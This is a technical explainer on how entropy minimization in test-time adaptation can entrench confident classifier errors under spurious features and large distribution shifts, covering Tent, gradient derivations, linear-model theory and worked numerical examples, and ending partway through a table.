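# How entropy minimization can reinforce confident mistakes under spurious features and severe shift

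## How entropy minimization changes a model without labels

Entropy minimization adapts a trained machine-learning model to new data that nobody has labeled with the right answers. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. Developers train it on labeled examples, and its accuracy tends to drop on inputs that differ from them, such as photographs taken in fog, drawings when it was trained on photographs, or real street scenes when the training scenes came from a video game. Entropy minimization adjusts the model to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident, and on many standard tests the predictions also become more accurate. However, the same adjustment can make wrong predictions more confident without correcting them, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two cases while it runs.

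### The setting and its vocabulary

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The training data are the source data, and the source model is the model trained on them, before any adaptation. The target data are the unlabeled inputs the model receives in use. Test-time adaptation updates the model on those inputs while it is making predictions on them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places it within a larger family of methods that use signals from test inputs to change a deployed model. These methods differ mostly in the signal they use, and entropy minimization uses the model's own confidence.

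A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Prediction entropy is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

The entropy of a prediction is calculated from the model's class probabilities, without the true label. It is near zero when almost all the probability is on one class, and largest when the probability is spread evenly. With ten classes and natural logarithms, an even spread has entropy 2.30, while a prediction that puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others has entropy 0.50.

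The model's prediction is the class with the highest probability. A prediction used as if it were the true label is called a pseudo-label. Self-training means training a model on pseudo-labels or on some other function of its own predictions. Entropy minimization is therefore a form of self-training, even though it doesn't assign explicit labels.

### Tent, one batch at a time

Most later work uses *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) as its baseline. Tent adjusts a deliberately small set of parameters. Entropy terms were already common in training, alongside a loss on labeled data or some other objective, but Tent uses entropy as its only loss and minimizes it at test time.

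Tent acts on a network's normalization layers. Such a layer takes each channel of features (the responses of one learned detector across the image) and does two things to it. It subtracts the channel's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. Then it multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β.

In an ordinary network, μ, σ, γ and β all come from training. Tent discards the source values of μ and σ, keeps the scales γ and shifts β as starting points, and freezes every other parameter. The scales and shifts make up less than one percent of the model's parameters.

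Then the target data start to arrive. A batch comes in, 64 images in the ImageNet runs and 128 in the others. As it passes through the network, each normalization layer in turn computes a fresh μ and σ from this batch. The last layer gives a probability distribution for every image, and these are the predictions that count. Tent computes their entropy, works backwards through the network to find how the entropy changes with each γ and β, and takes one gradient step of size η:

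γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ,  β ← β − η ∂H/∂β.

(The diagram in the original paper shows a plus sign before the gradient, but lowering the entropy requires a minus sign.) Tent makes its predictions for the current batch before this update, so the update affects only the next batch, which goes through the same cycle with the altered scales and shifts. The loop has no stopping rule and continues as long as data arrive. In an offline variant, Tent updates on the whole target set before making its final predictions.

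Tent re-estimates μ and σ and also minimizes entropy. The re-estimation can be used alone, and Wang and colleagues report its results separately. On the most severe level of CIFAR-100-C, a set of small images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the source model had an error of 67.2 percent. New statistics alone reduced that to 42.6 percent, and full Tent reduced it to 37.3 percent, so the entropy step accounted for about five of the thirty points. On ImageNet-C, the large-scale counterpart, the entropy step reduced the error from 49.9 to 44.0 percent. These gains are real, but comparing Tent only with the untouched source model overstates the effect of entropy minimization, because much of the improvement comes from normalization.

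Tent updates only γ and β for stability. When Wang and colleagues used the entropy gradient to update all parameters, the result never improved on the source model. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but further optimization made the results worse. However, on a benchmark that goes from rendered 3D models to real photographs, updating everything except the final classifier gave 39.6 percent error, compared with 45.6 percent for Tent's usual choice. More recent methods often keep the small parameter set. For example, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, update only the scale and shift of the layer-normalization layers in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions.

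### Why anyone expected this to work

Wang and colleagues argue that "certainty can serve as supervision during testing" because confident predictions are more often right. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, they found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. Heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the loss measured against the true labels, and the two had a strong rank correlation as the corruption increased.

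That evidence compares the predictions of a fixed model and supports using entropy as a gauge of error. Tent goes further by minimizing entropy, but making a prediction more confident doesn't necessarily make it correct, even if confident predictions are usually right. The Tent paper reports that across all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, most points moved to lower entropy and lower loss after adaptation. The rank correlation between the two changes was positive but weak, at 0.22. Niu and colleagues say the method assumes that confident predictions on target data are usually correct, and they warn that entropy objectives can reinforce confident mistakes under severe shifts.

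### The direction of the gradient

With two classes only the difference between the logits matters. Call it z, so that the probability of the positive class is p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The prediction is positive when z > 0 and negative when z < 0. The entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Differentiating with respect to p gives −log p + log(1 − p), which is −log(p/(1 − p)), and that is just −z. The sigmoid has derivative dp/dz = p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

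dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is always positive, so the sign of the gradient depends only on z. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, changing z by an amount proportional to +z p(1 − p). This moves positive logits up and negative logits down, further from zero in both cases.

The size of the push depends on how confident the prediction is. It is zero at z = 0, where the model is undecided, because the entropy curve is flat at its peak. It grows to a maximum of about 0.224 near |z| = 1.54, where the favored class has a probability of about 0.82, then falls to 0.07 at |z| = 4. Moderately confident predictions therefore account for most of an update.

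For more than two classes, a proof in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) uses the general form, a sum over pairs of classes:

∂H/∂z_i = −Σ_l p_l p_i log(p_i/p_l).

With two classes this reduces to the expression above. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, study the entropy of a prediction averaged over several crops of an image, and their pairwise formula has the same structure. They read each term as a gate times a direction. The gate is the product of the two probabilities, which is close to zero unless both classes have substantial probability. The logarithm gives the direction, and its sign depends only on which class is ahead, not on how reliable that lead is. A narrow lead therefore gives the same direction as a wide one, although the force is smaller.

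Suppose a model gives a picture probability 0.5 for the wrong class, 0.4 for the true class and 0.1 for another. One entropy-minimization step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, raises the wrong class to 0.54 and lowers the true class to 0.38. Huang and colleagues examined CLIP's errors on images with simulated frost and found that the true class was only slightly behind the predicted class in a substantial share of them. They argue that making the model more confident in its top prediction suppresses a correct answer that was still recoverable.

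### Equal loss for opposite answers

Swapping the two class probabilities in a two-class prediction does not change its entropy, so H(p) = H(1 − p). Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma about logits in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, H(sigmoid(z)) = H(sigmoid(−z)) for every z. The lemma holds because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), so flipping the sign of the logit only swaps the two terms of the entropy sum. With more classes, entropy stays the same under any reordering of the class probabilities.

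A model that is 99 percent sure of "positive" on some input thus has the same loss there as one that is 99 percent sure of "negative". Likewise, if a model is confident everywhere, flipping its answers on any subset of the target data leaves the total entropy unchanged. In a two-class problem, exactly one of the original and flipped models is right on each flipped input, so their error rates on that subset add up to one, and they differ unless each model is right exactly half the time. (Shamsi and colleagues give a different exception, that the true labels are constant on the subset, but the error rates can also be equal when the labels vary. If one input is truly positive and another truly negative, a model that calls both positive and a model that calls both negative each make one error.) Shamsi and colleagues also report that repeated runs of one adaptation method ended at nearly the same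 entropy but quite different accuracies.

The lemma is about the loss, however, and several solutions can have equal loss. Gradient descent starts from the source model and moves downhill, so the source model's predictions determine which of these solutions it reaches. This helps to the extent that those predictions are right.

A model can also reach near-zero entropy by giving the same confident answer to every input, an end state called collapse. Wang and colleagues optimize over batches to block a different shortcut, in which each prediction moves to its own most probable class. Shared parameters make that shortcut harder, but they do not rule out a constant answer.

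### How a prediction can change sides

Minimizing entropy on a single two-class example in small steps cannot correct a wrong prediction. To change the predicted class, the logit would have to pass through zero, where entropy is highest, but each step moves it away from zero.

But the method does not adjust logits directly. It adjusts parameters, and many examples share them. Sukumar and Thayasiyam write the relation as a chain rule that holds for any differentiable model: the gradient for the parameters is the gradient for the logits multiplied by the matrix of derivatives of logits with respect to parameters. They stress that the logit gradient describes a force, and that which logits actually rise is a separate matter. Carrying the chain rule one step further for two classes, a small step of size η changes the logit of example i by approximately

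Δz_i ≈ η Σ_j K_ij z_j p_j(1 − p_j),

where K_ij measures how far the logits of examples i and j respond to the same parameters. The term j = i always pushes z_i further out, since K_ii cannot be negative. An entropy step can flip the prediction only when terms from other examples outweigh it. (In Tent the re-estimated means and standard deviations can flip predictions as well, before any gradient step, and these too are quantities that the whole batch shares.)

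A small invented case makes this concrete. Three examples, A, B and C, have logits 1.5, 1.5 and −0.3, and the only adjustable parameter is a bias added to all of them. The model therefore calls A and B positive with a probability of 0.82 each, and leans towards negative on C, with a probability of 0.57. The contributions to the gradient of the summed entropy are:

| Example | Logit before | Gradient −z p(1 − p) | Logit after a unit step |
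|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.224 | 1.874 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.224 | 1.874 |
| C | −0.3 | +0.073 | 0.074 |
| Sum | | −0.374 | |

Descent raises the bias by 0.374, which moves C from negative to positive. C's entropy rises slightly, from 0.682 to 0.692, but the total entropy falls from 1.63 to 1.48 because the predictions for A and B become more certain.

The procedure has no labels, so the logits, the gradient, the step and the fall in entropy are the same whether the three examples are truly positive or truly negative. If all three are positive, the step corrects the model's one error and raises accuracy from two thirds to one. If all three are negative, the step makes the model's one correct prediction wrong and lowers accuracy from one third to zero. A and B then become what this report calls entrenched errors, wrong predictions that adaptation makes more confident instead of correcting.

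Entropy minimization can help when the model is right on the examples that dominate the sum and the uncertain examples respond to the parameters in the same way. The update then moves predictions on the uncertain examples toward the correct answers. It is not enough for confident predictions to be right more often, because the update also depends on how similarly the two groups respond to the parameters.

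The result also depends on how much weight each prediction gets. Training on a pseudo-label with the usual cross-entropy loss also moves each logit away from zero, but the size of the push equals one minus the probability of the predicted class, so the least certain predictions get the most weight. With the same three logits, A and B would each push the bias up by 0.182 and C would push it down by 0.426. The bias would fall by 0.061, and C would stay negative. If one accepted pseudo-labels only above a confidence threshold, as the pseudo-label baseline in the Tent experiments does, C could drop out of the sum. The bias would then rise by 0.365, and C would become positive. Entropy minimization resembles the version with a threshold in that it gives little weight to predictions near the boundary. Niu and colleagues describe the same hazard in self-generated labels as confirmation bias.

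### Signal features and spurious features

Examples share parameters because they share features, so it matters which features a model relies on. A signal feature is a property of the input that determines the label in both the source and target data. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the source data, but in the target data it correlates with the opposite label or with neither.

Waterbirds, one of the test sets that Shamsi and colleagues use, is built around such a conflict. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's body is the signal feature and the background is the spurious one. In the source pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can score well on the source data with either feature or a mixture of the two.

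Suppose a picture shows a waterbird in a wood, and positive logits mean "waterbird". The bird's body contributes +0.8 to the logit and the trees contribute −2.0 (these numbers are again illustrative). The logit is therefore −1.2, and the model predicts "landbird" with a probability of 0.77. By the gradient above, the entropy step pushes this logit further down. The push acts through the parameters that produced the logit, including those that respond to trees, and it combines with the pushes from the other pictures in the batch. Whether the weight on the background grows or shrinks depends on conditions that take some theory to state. The prediction's confidence doesn't show which feature produced it, since a probability of 0.77 has the same entropy whether it comes from the trees or the beak.

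Texture and shape form a second pair, though a less tidy one because texture is often a good cue, as fur is for a cat. But a model that recognizes cats mainly by fur does poorly on blurred photos and line drawings, which lose the fur but keep the outline. If a picture combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, such a model would predict "elephant", possibly with high confidence.

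DeYO is an adaptation method meant to distinguish the two without labels. As Shamsi and colleagues describe it, DeYO cuts an image into patches, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the pseudo-label drops. Shuffling breaks up the object's outline but preserves most of the local texture, so a small drop suggests that the prediction didn't depend on shape. DeYO leaves such images out of the update, with a threshold of 0.3 in their experiments. The test adds information that entropy lacks, but it measures only how much a prediction depends on cues that shuffling disturbs. A prediction based on a background of trees should mostly survive the shuffle and fail the test, because trees cut into squares are still recognizable. A prediction based on a watermark's position could pass, because shuffling can move the watermark.

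## Theory of when entropy minimization strengthens a spurious feature

An entropy minimization step on a picture of a waterbird in a forest changes the classifier's weights on both the bird and the trees. Whether the trees gain or lose influence depends on the rest of the target data and on the source model's initial weights. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this for a linear classifier. Its main result is favorable, showing that under stated conditions entropy minimization removes a spurious feature completely, even though the objective does not identify that feature as spurious. It also describes two cases in which entropy minimization makes the classifier rely on the feature more. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced DeYO, gives a less favorable result for a spurious feature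 whose correlation with the label reverses.

### A linear model in which the cue turns into noise

In the model of Chen and colleagues every input has a signal part x₁ and a spurious part x₂. The classifier computes a weighted score,

w·x = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂,

and predicts the label, +1 or −1, from the sign of the score. In the source data x₂ correlates with the label, so training gives it some weight. In the target data the two labels are equally common and x₁ still carries the label, but x₂ is Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent of both x₁ and the label. The cue is still present in every target input. It has only stopped meaning anything.

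In place of the entropy, Chen and colleagues minimize exp(−|t|), where t is the score. Like the entropy, this function peaks at zero and falls off on both sides. The algorithm starts from the source classifier, takes a gradient step on the average loss L(w) over the target data, rescales the weights to length one, and repeats:

w ← (w − η∇L(w)) / ‖w − η∇L(w)‖.

Without the rescaling, the classifier could lower its loss by multiplying all its weights by a large number. The algorithm is not given information about which coordinates are spurious, and the results also hold if a rotation mixes the two kinds of feature.

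With this loss, entropy minimization coincides with a version of pseudo-labeling that relabels the target data after every gradient step. The reason is that exp(−|t|) and exp(−ty) have the same derivative in t when y is the current sign of t. The results therefore apply to both procedures. (With the exact entropy the two weight undecided examples differently, so the equivalence depends on the substitute loss.)

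### How the loss depends on the spurious spread

Take one target input and hold its signal score μ = w₁·x₁ fixed. If one redraws the spurious part many times, the total score varies around μ with standard deviation

σ = √(w₂ᵀΣ₂w₂),

where Σ₂ is the covariance of x₂. Call σ the spurious spread. It is the only route by which w₂ affects the average loss, so the fate of the spurious weight comes down to whether a larger σ raises or lowers

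g_σ(μ) = E[exp(−|μ + σZ|)], with Z a standard Gaussian.

Far from the decision boundary, a larger spread raises the loss. Nearly all the redrawn scores then lie on the same side of zero, where exp(−|t|) is convex, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For example, moving a score from 3 to 4 lowers the loss by less than moving it from 3 to 2 raises it. A larger spread lowers the loss close to the boundary. The loss is highest at a score of zero, so if an input's signal score is zero, variation in either direction reduces its loss.

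The following values of g_σ(μ) are a calculation for illustration.

| Signal score μ | Spread 0 | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.523 | 0.336 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.148 |

With signal score 0, raising the spread from 0 to 1 lowers the expected loss from 1 to about 0.523, so gradient descent increases the spurious weight. With signal score 3, the same change raises the loss from about 0.050 to 0.081, so the spurious weight shrinks. With signal score 1, in the middle row, the loss rises until the spread reaches about 0.71 and then falls. Gradient descent therefore reduces the spurious weight if the spread starts below that value and increases it if the spread starts above, even with the same data and signal score. The theorems need a condition on how heavily the source model already uses the spurious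 feature because the outcome depends on this starting point.

The step from spread to weights is short. Since σ grows in proportion to the length of w₂, the chain rule gives

⟨∇_{w₂}L, w₂⟩ = σ ∂L/∂σ.

(The published derivation has a different positive factor here, which doesn't affect the sign.) Lemma 4.1 in the paper establishes that this quantity is not negative under the conditions of the two theorems, so each gradient step shortens w₂. A companion lemma shows that the step also lengthens w₁, and w₂ therefore still loses ground after the rescaling. Chen and colleagues don't locate the change of sign exactly. They prove that a larger spread raises the loss whenever |μ| exceeds a bound r(σ), which for spreads up to about 3.19 is

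r(σ) = σ² + σ√(2 log(4√2/(√π σ))).

At σ = 1 this gives 2.52, whereas solving for the change of sign directly gives about 1.30. The bound is safe but loose.

The proofs use exp(−|t|) in place of the entropy, and this choice also matters. Chen and colleagues describe it as equal to the entropy up to a constant factor, but the ratio of entropy to exp(−|t|) rises from 0.69 at t = 0 to 3.8 at t = 3 and 11 at t = 10. The substitute has a sharp peak at zero and is convex everywhere else. The exact entropy has a rounded top and is concave wherever |t| is below about 1.54, which is also where its gradient is strongest. Inside that range, even a very small spread lowers the expected entropy. At signal score 1, raising the spread from 0 to 0.5 increases the substitute loss from 0.368 to 0.408 but decreases the expected entropy from 0.582 to 0.569. The range of examples that push the spurious weight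 upward is therefore wider for the entropy than for the substitute, at least when the spread is small. In an experiment with colored digits, Chen and colleagues found that the two losses had the same effect on target accuracy, but the theorems apply to the substitute.

### Two cases in which the spurious weight grows

The simplest failure, Example 3.1 in the paper, is a classifier that doesn't use the signal. If w₁ = 0, every input has signal score zero and belongs in the top row of the table. Increasing |w₂| moves every prediction away from the boundary and lowers the loss. Because x₂ is independent of x₁ and symmetric around zero, the contributions to the w₁ gradient from positive and negative scores cancel. The gradient is exactly zero, so w₁ stays at zero.

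Consider a classifier with weight w₁ on a signal feature x₁ and weight w₂ on a spurious feature x₂. When w₁ = 0 and the algorithm has rescaled the weights to length one, |w₂| cannot grow, so the classifier's direction can change only if w₁ moves away from zero. To second order around w₁ = 0, this change lowers the loss if the mean square of x₁ is larger than the variance of x₂, and raises it if the mean square is smaller. A spurious feature with a large enough variance therefore creates a bad local minimum at w₁ = 0, and minimizing the loss keeps the classifier there.

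Chen and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic, since a source classifier that ignored the signal would have very poor target accuracy. Example 3.2 shows that the problem can occur even when the initial loss is low. Suppose that most target inputs have very large signal scores and a small group has scores near zero. The inputs with large scores contribute almost no gradient, because the loss is already flat there. The inputs with scores near zero push the spurious weight up, as in the first example, and no other gradient counteracts the increase.

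An invented example shows that a majority of less confident predictions can better protect the classifier from a spurious feature. Suppose 5 percent of the inputs have signal score 0 and the other 95 percent have score 12. Raising the spread from 0 to 1 cuts the average loss from 0.050 to 0.026, so the spurious weight grows. If the 95 percent have score 3 instead, the same change raises the average loss from 0.097 to 0.103, so the spurious weight shrinks. Adaptation can therefore strengthen a spurious feature even when average entropy is low beforehand.

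When an input's signal score is exactly zero, noise determines its prediction, which is right half the time regardless of the size of w₂. In this idealized case, the growth of w₂ during adaptation leaves accuracy unchanged but entrenches the errors by making the wrong predictions more confident. If the minority's signal scores are small but still informative, the added noise also overrides some correct predictions.

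### Conditions under which the spurious weight vanishes

Self-training succeeds only if the examples classified correctly and confidently help remove the spurious feature, which requires some of them to lie at intermediate distances from the decision boundary. Theorem 3.1's assumptions about the data and the source classifier ensure that some do.

The signal must be a mixture of components, each with a single peak in every direction. Each component must be log-concave with constant α, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downward at a rate of at least α, which keeps the component from being too wide. It must also be log-smooth with constant β, meaning that the size of this curvature is at most β, which keeps the component from being too narrow or abrupt. Together, these conditions rule out isolated spikes of probability with nothing between them. A Gaussian component with variance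 s² has α = β = 1/s².

The components must also be well separated from the boundary. Some classifier that uses only the signal must have a loss of at most τκ, where τ is the share of the smallest component and κ is a constant that depends on α and β. Because the total loss is an average over components, the factor τ keeps the loss of every component at or below κ, including a small one like the 5 percent minority above.

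The source classifier must satisfy three further conditions:

- its signal weights have length at least one half;
- its spurious variance σ² is below a small constant times the smallest of several quantities, one of which is 1 (the paper suggests 0.03 for the constant, so the spread may be at most about 0.17);
- its own loss on the target data is at most τκ.

Finally, the step size must be small, and the average loss must be smooth in the weights, which has to be assumed because exp(−|t|) has a kink at zero. Under these assumptions, the length of the spurious weight vector w₂ falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the same holds with probability 1 − δ if there are on the order of (1/ε⁴) log(1/δ) unlabeled inputs, so halving ε takes about sixteen times as much data.

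Theorem 3.1 bounds the spurious weight but not the final accuracy. Theorem 3.2 bounds the accuracy too, but only when the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class, with means γ and −γ and equal variances. If the source classifier's target error is at most a threshold ρ, the weights converge to the best linear classifier of the allowed length, which puts all its weight on the signal.

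Chen and colleagues' formulas set a much stricter requirement on the source classifier than their phrase "decently accurate" suggests. Working out ρ shows that the error Theorem 3.2 permits never exceeds about 0.8 percent, whatever the variances and the length of the weights. In Theorem 3.1, components shaped like a standard Gaussian (α = β = 1) give a κ below 10⁻¹⁰, and a loss that small requires scores with an average magnitude above 23. Almost no source model would meet these requirements under a serious distribution shift.

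These thresholds reflect the method of proof more than the behavior of the algorithm. In a simulated Gaussian mixture in the same paper, a source classifier with 95.9 percent target accuracy improved to 97.5 percent, the best attainable. Much lower accuracy can be enough in a special case. Suppose that, within each class, the signal has the same variance as a single spurious feature. Then every weight vector of length one produces the same total spread, and the loss depends only on the mean score w₁γ. Small steps rotate the weights toward the signal whenever w₁γ is positive, which means the source classifier has better than 50 percent target accuracy. The proof of the theorem requires w₂ to shrink before rescaling, but in this case w₂ can grow before rescaling as long as w₁ grows proportionally faster.

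So the theorems give sufficient conditions but do not locate where entropy minimization begins to fail. The mechanism they describe has more lasting value. Examples with a strong signal score reduce the spurious weight, examples near the boundary increase it, and the outcome depends on the balance between the two and on the initial spread.

### When a single sample is harmful

The analysis so far assumed that the cue becomes noise in the target data. Its correlation with the label can also reverse, so that most waterbirds in the target data appear on land. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* contains a proposition about single samples for this case.

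The setting is again a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. An input x has factors v(x) with values between 0 and 1, for example how much of a waterbird's shape and how much water the picture contains. The logit is a = θ·v(x), the pseudo-label ŷ is its sign, and p is the probability of the label +1. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average factors of the two true classes in the target data. The paper defines a sample as harmful if an entropy step on it reduces the gap between the mean logits of the two classes, θ·m₊ − θ·m₋. Proposition 1 states that this happens when

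ŷ v(x)·(m₊ − m₋) < 0.

The proof takes three lines. For a linear model, the entropy gradient moves the weights by

Δθ = η a p(1 − p) v(x) = ŷ C v(x), with C = η|a|p(1 − p) > 0.

The logit of any other input x′ then changes by ŷ C v(x)·v(x′). Averaging this change over each class and subtracting gives

change in the gap = C ŷ v(x)·(m₊ − m₋),

and since C is positive, the rest of the expression decides the sign.

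Take two factors, shape and background, with invented values. A picture has shape 0.2 and background 0.9, and the model assigns it to the positive class. Suppose that in the target data the positive class exceeds the negative class by 0.4 in average shape and falls short of it by 0.8 in average background. The condition gives

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0.08 − 0.72 = −0.64,

so the picture is harmful. The update strengthens the weights on the factors that the picture contains, mostly background, and background now belongs mainly to the other class.

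A step on a low-entropy picture can still be harmful. Let the weights be 3 for shape and 4 for background. The picture's logit is then 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2, which gives a probability of 0.985 and an entropy of 0.077. A second picture with shape 1.0 and background 0.3 has the same logit, 3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2, and so the same entropy. Its value in the condition is 0.40 − 0.24 = +0.16, and a step on it widens the gap. Entropy depends on the factors only through the sum θ·v(x), but harm depends on which factors make up that sum. A method that adapts only on low-entropy samples would therefore accept both pictures or reject both.

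Confidence affects the size of the change through C, so a very confident harmful sample does less damage per step than a moderately confident one.

The condition also does not involve the true label, so a correctly classified picture can be harmful if the prediction rests on the background, and a misclassified picture can be helpful. Over a whole data set, however, accuracy and helpfulness are connected. Suppose the classes are equally common, every sample has the same C, and the model's mistakes are independent of the factors. If the pseudo-labels are right with probability q, the average change in the gap is then proportional to (2q − 1)‖m₊ − m₋‖², which is positive exactly when the model is right more than half the time. The assumption about mistakes is the weak point. Classical results on learning from two independent views of the data rest on a similar assumption, but Chen and colleagues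 set it aside because a source classifier with a spurious feature makes mistakes that depend on the input. With such mistakes, accuracy above one half does not guarantee a positive average change.

Proposition 1 covers only one update and describes the gap in mean logits, not accuracy. Doubling all the weights, for example, doubles the gap without changing any prediction. The condition also cannot be applied directly during adaptation, because calculating m₊ and m₋ requires target labels. DeYO's patch-shuffling test is a substitute, but it also assumes that shape stays correlated with the label after the shift.

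### Noise and reversal are different problems

The two analyses measure different kinds of harm. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, both classes have the same average background, so the background term in m₊ − m₋ is zero. A step that puts more weight on the background leaves this gap in mean logits unchanged, so it is not harmful under Proposition 1. But the step makes scores within each class vary more, and more of them land on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues track this spread. A reversed cue instead moves the class means, which their model does not allow for.

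Suppose the cue reverses in the special case with equal variances, so that the signal mean follows the label while the spurious mean opposes it. Each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in both features, and the two class means mirror each other. If the weights have length one, the loss again depends only on the size of the mean score. A source classifier with target accuracy above 50 percent rotates toward the best available classifier, which gives the reversed cue a negative weight. A source classifier below 50 percent rotates toward the exact mirror image of the best one, which is wrong as often as the best one is right. The weights 3 and 4 from the example above give accuracy below 50 percent, because 3 × 0.4 + 4 × (−0.8) = −2.0, so on average the model already scores the wrong class higher.

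A reversed cue is thus more dangerous in one respect than a cue that has turned into noise, which can pull a source model's accuracy down toward chance but not below it. A reversed cue can make the model wrong most of the time, and entropy minimization then moves it in the wrong direction from the first step. But a cue with a reliable negative correlation still carries information that a model could use.

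*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* objects that the assumptions of Chen and colleagues are hardly practical, because they require an accurate source model and a spurious feature that "does not exist in the target domain". The objection about source accuracy is fair, and the numbers above strengthen it. The objection about the spurious feature misdescribes Chen and colleagues' theoretical model, in which the feature does exist in the target data but is no longer correlated with the label. That assumption is plausible when someone collects a broad unlabeled sample to replace a biased labeled one, which is the use Chen and colleagues recommend. It does not hold when the correlation reverses in the target domain.

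### What remains unproved for deep networks

Both sets of results take the features as given and let the algorithm adjust one weight for each. A deep network computes its features, so an update to an early layer changes what the later weights act on. Tent's scales and shifts can weaken a background cue separately only if some channels respond mainly to background, and neither theory shows when this happens. The linear models also omit Tent's re-estimation of batch statistics. Real backgrounds are not Gaussian either, though the Jensen argument needs only variation that averages to zero and mostly stays on one side of the boundary. Chen and colleagues trained small networks on images to see whether the same pattern appears, but their evidence for networks is entirely experimental.

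More recent theory has not closed this gap. In a 2026 review, Niu and colleagues find no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation, only results for particular objectives, update rules and kinds of data. They also report a result that qualifies the equivalence between entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling. In a two-class Gaussian model, gradient descent on "conjugate" pseudo-labels, which are derived from the loss function used in source training, can approach an optimal predictor where ordinary hard pseudo-labels can fail. Another survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), credits a 2025 paper by Duan and colleagues with showing, theoretically and experimentally, that entropy minimization can be degenerate.

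The closest recent work on spurious features is *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025). It analyzes a procedure related to entropy minimization, in which a strong pre-trained model, the student, learns from the pseudo-labels of a weaker one, the teacher. The fraction of examples from a minority group, such as waterbirds on land, can differ between the teacher's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data. If the fractions are equal, the student always outperforms the teacher given enough pseudo-labels. If they differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited pseudo-labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the fractions grows.

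This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, in whose analysis a difference between source and target data allows the correction, but the two procedures differ. Liu and colleagues keep the teacher fixed and train the student to fit its numerical outputs by regression. Their procedure involves no relabeling and no reward for moving scores away from a boundary, so it lacks the effect that shrinks the spurious weight in the table above.

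Their remedy is to retrain the student, after it has learned from the teacher, on the examples about which it is most confident. This improved results on Waterbirds and other benchmarks when the two fractions were far apart. Proposition 1 suggests a limit to the remedy, because training on a pseudo-label moves a linear model's weights in the same direction, ŷ v(x), as an entropy step does. If a cue has reversed and the student relies on it, the most confident examples may be the harmful ones.

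## Theory of large shifts and overlapping classes

Entropy minimization can reinforce errors even when the data contain no spurious features. It moves a classifier's decision boundary away from the inputs, which helps if few inputs lie between the classes and the source model's boundary starts in that gap. After a large shift, the boundary may start outside the gap. When classes overlap, there may be no gap, or the widest gap may be in the wrong place.

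### The sparse-boundary assumption

The reliance on gaps comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, choose the parameters that maximize

(log-likelihood of the known labels) − λ × (summed prediction entropy on the unlabeled inputs),

where λ sets the weight of the unlabeled data. They point out that inputs carry no information about labels unless the modeler assumes some connection between the two. They assume that the classes overlap little. A model with limited weights is uncertain near its boundary, so it can lower its entropy by placing the boundary where inputs are rare. The sparse-boundary assumption is that the true boundary also runs there.

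In tests with two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, the entropy term reduced the average error from 14.9 to 14.1 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for a model that had every label. Unlabeled data helped most when the classes barely overlapped. Grandvalet and Bengio also built a case that violates the assumption, in which the true boundary cuts each of two clusters in half. They chose λ by cross-validation on the labeled examples. In this case the procedure set λ close to zero, and the model did about as well as one trained on the labels alone. Tent has no labeled examples for choosing λ, so it has no way to reduce the weight of the entropy term when the assumption is false.

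### A shift that moves both classes across the boundary

A one-dimensional example shows how the size of a shift matters. Each input is a number x, and the model predicts positive to the right of a movable boundary b and negative to the left. The loss is exp(−|x − b|), which Chen and colleagues also use in place of entropy. In the source data, the negative class is at −2, the positive class at +2, and the boundary at 0. The two classes are equally common.

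Suppose every input shifts right by 1, so that the classes are at −1 and 3. The boundary is still between them. For any boundary in that range the average loss is

L(b) = e⁻² cosh(b − 1),

which is lowest at b = 1, exactly midway. Gradient descent moves the boundary from 0 to 1 and reduces the loss from 0.209 to 0.135.

Now suppose the shift is 3, so that the classes are at 1 and 5. Both are to the right of the boundary, so the model classifies every input as positive. Each input pushes the boundary further left, and nothing pushes it back.

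| Boundary b | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.135 | 100% |
| 0 (source model) | 0.187 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.069 | 50% |
| −3 | 0.009 | 50% |

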